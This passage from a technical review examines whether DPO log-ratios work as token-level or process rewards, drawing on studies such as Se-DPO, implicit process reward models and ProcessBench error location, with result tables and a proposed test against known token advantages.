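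They argue that this explains an earlier complaint, that DPO gives large scores to punctuation and line breaks, because those scores reflect an early stage of training. The ranking stabilizes later but can still be wrong. They also found that log-ratios fluctuated most where the reference policy was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the policy's entropy and the variance of the log-ratio. A large log-ratio at such a position may be mostly noise.

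Se-DPO uses a small network to compute each token's weight in the loss from the size of its log-ratio and the reference entropy. The weights average 1 within each answer and change as training continues. In a separate run that tracked these weights, the top 20% of tokens by weight early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the final top 20%. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM. The first two columns are win rates without a length correction.

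| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed token weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Zhao and colleagues take the gap between the last two rows as evidence that token weights must keep changing. But they computed the fixed weights after a warm-up that by default lasts 4% of training, when the log-ratios are still close to zero. Weights from a finished DPO run would be a fairer comparison. The fall on MT-Bench, where a judge rates each answer in a conversation, also makes it harder to conclude that Se-DPO found the tokens that matter.

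Se-DPO's weights don't fit the operator analysis exactly either. They depend on the chosen token and the rest of the answer, not just the state, so the normalizing terms no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the leftover terms and call their loss an approximation. They also specify that their token reward is the DPO log-ratio itself, because shaping would allow other token rewards.

### Log-ratios as process rewards

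Mathematics offers a more direct test because people can check each step of a solution. A process reward model scores each step, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed labeling only whole solutions as correct or incorrect, training a model on those labels, and using its log-ratios to score the steps.

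Their justification is an identity. Let r_θ(y) be β times the log-ratio of a whole solution. Then, for its first t tokens,

β Σ_{i≤t} ln[π(y_i|s_i)/π_ref(y_i|s_i)] = β ln E_ref[ exp(r_θ(y)/β) | first t tokens ].

The right-hand side is the earlier formula for the penalized value of a prefix, with the model's own final score as the reward. The identity holds even for untrained models, as does the claim that a language model is a Q-function, so it doesn't imply that the score predicts correctness.

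Yuan and colleagues trained on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Three other models then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each solution's score was its lowest step score, and the solution with the highest score became the answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models and the three solution counts.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
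|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 39.1% |
| Likelihood under the scorer before this training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, which estimates step labels | 47.8% |
| Log-ratios after DPO | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd estimates step labels by completing each partial solution several times, and it needed at least 38 times as much computation as the DPO-trained scorer. Adding these labels to the DPO-trained scorer changed the average by less than 0.3 points. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels are noisy and that a better training method might still benefit from them.

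The log-ratios clearly help to select answers, but they can do this without locating errors, because a low score anywhere in a bad solution is enough. The DPO-trained scorer also got worse at solving problems itself, with accuracy on the same test falling from 45.2% to 25.8%. A policy close to the optimum for a reward on correct answers should have improved. One explanation is that probability moved to solutions that no pair covered, while the log-ratios still ranked the kinds of solution in the pairs well. Good rankings therefore don't show that training reached the predicted policy.

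*AgentRM* (2025) extends the same idea to agents. It fits each trajectory's log-ratio to a progress score from the environment, with 16 trajectories per task, and then uses each action's log-ratio as its process reward.

### Finding the wrong step

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested answer selection and error location with the same models. They trained scorers on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They tested error location on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score combines how well a scorer finds the errors with how well it accepts solutions that have none. Q-RM is a separate model that scores tokens explicitly.

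| Base model | Selection: DPO | Selection: Q-RM | Location: DPO | Location: Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 37.7 |

In answer selection, DPO is within a point of Q-RM for every model. In error location, it is 10.4 points behind for one model and 5.8 for another, but slightly ahead for a third. Gao and colleagues attribute the gaps to the training objective, which constrains only the total log-ratio and so leaves the scores of single steps "weakly identified". The ProcessBench solutions are also formatted differently from the training solutions, which may explain some of the gap.

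They then trained a model to use the average log-ratio of each partial solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. This raised the error-location scores to 39.1, 45.6, 34.0 and 38.3, in the order of the table. The labels still covered only whole solutions, so the improvement came from applying them to every partial solution. But the average log-ratio no longer has the meaning DPO gives it, because this loss trains it to predict success rather than represent an optimal policy.

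Even in this model, the scores of single tokens barely predicted whether the final answer was correct. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried five likely next tokens at each, and had the model finish every version once. Over 2,500 continuations, the correlation between a token's score and a correct final answer was 0.02. The score of the whole prefix was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.64. The AUC is the chance that a successful continuation scores above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5.

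The low correlation is weaker evidence against the token scores than it seems. Suppose single tokens typically change the chance of success by 5 percentage points around an average of 40%. Even a score that measured this change perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the outcome of one attempt. The measured correlation rules out a score that good, but with a sampling error of at least 0.02, it can't distinguish a slightly useful score from a useless one.

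Token scores can also serve as extra rewards in reinforcement learning. PRIME does this with log-ratios from a model that it keeps retraining on the policy's new solutions. Gao and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | GRPO, final answers only | GRPO plus DPO scores | PRIME | GRPO plus prefix-trained scores |
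|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

DPO's scores helped two models and hurt the other two, as did PRIME's. The prefix-trained scores helped all four, although the last one improved by only 0.1 points.

### New prompts and new answers

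Token scores are most useful on text outside the training data. If the total score of a new answer is unreliable, its token scores can't all be right. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's log-ratios with separate reward models by how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. The comparison used three base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, each trained on one of three preference datasets.

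On new examples from the same dataset, DPO and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the reward model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and DPO's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The difference remained when only the prompts or only the source of the answers changed.

The choice of scorer also affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, labeling new answers with either a separate reward model or the log-ratios. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model and to 11.1% with the log-ratios.

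*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves, under simplifying conditions, that log-ratios fail to generalize to answers absent from the training data. It contrasts this with Im and Li (2025), who proved under similar conditions that log-ratios can generalize well to new prompts when the possible answers stay the same.

Suppose every answer is one token and training changes only the output embeddings of tokens in the data. On a new prompt, the log-ratios can still rank answers that appeared in the data. But two answers that didn't appear keep their old logits, so their log-ratios are equal and can't be used to rank them. A separate reward model scores a representation of the whole answer, so it can apply what it learned from similar answers. This case exaggerates the problem, because real training changes the whole network and can give unseen tokens different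 scores.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment needs a task with known token rewards. If the set of possible texts is small enough, we can compute every value V(s) by working backward from the last token. We can then sample preference labels for whole answers from the Bradley-Terry model, train with DPO, and compare β times each token's log-ratio with its true advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which it equals at the optimum.

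We must also state which shaping convention the comparison uses. If we compared log-ratios with token rewards that arrive only at the end of the text, even the optimal policy would appear to make mistakes. Comparing them with advantages avoids this problem because advantages are the same in all the readings.

We should also compare different tokens after the same prefix, which avoids the correction that Nguyen and colleagues needed to compare across prefixes. The prefixes should be absent from the training data, since otherwise the test may only measure how well the model fitted those texts. Two control models would help, one that only sharpens the reference policy and one trained on shuffled labels.

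On real mathematics problems, marked errors are only a rough substitute for known rewards. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the first wrong step, because it may be unclear what counts as correct afterwards. An advantage also measures how much a step changes the value, which is different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a right final answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and an error lowers the reference policy's chance of success from 50% to 5%. At β = 1, the value falls by 0.54, close to the 0.62 for an error that makes success impossible. At β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, it falls by only 0.12, compared with 0.97 when success becomes impossible. When the penalty for departing from the reference policy is small, the policy can recover from an error and reach a right answer, so a wrong step may lower the value only slightly.

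For real text, we can instead estimate these chances by having the reference policy finish each partial solution many times. Separating a 50% chance of success from a 45% chance by two standard errors takes about 800 attempts from each of the two prefixes. This is too much compute for every token in a dataset, but feasible for a few hundred chosen positions.
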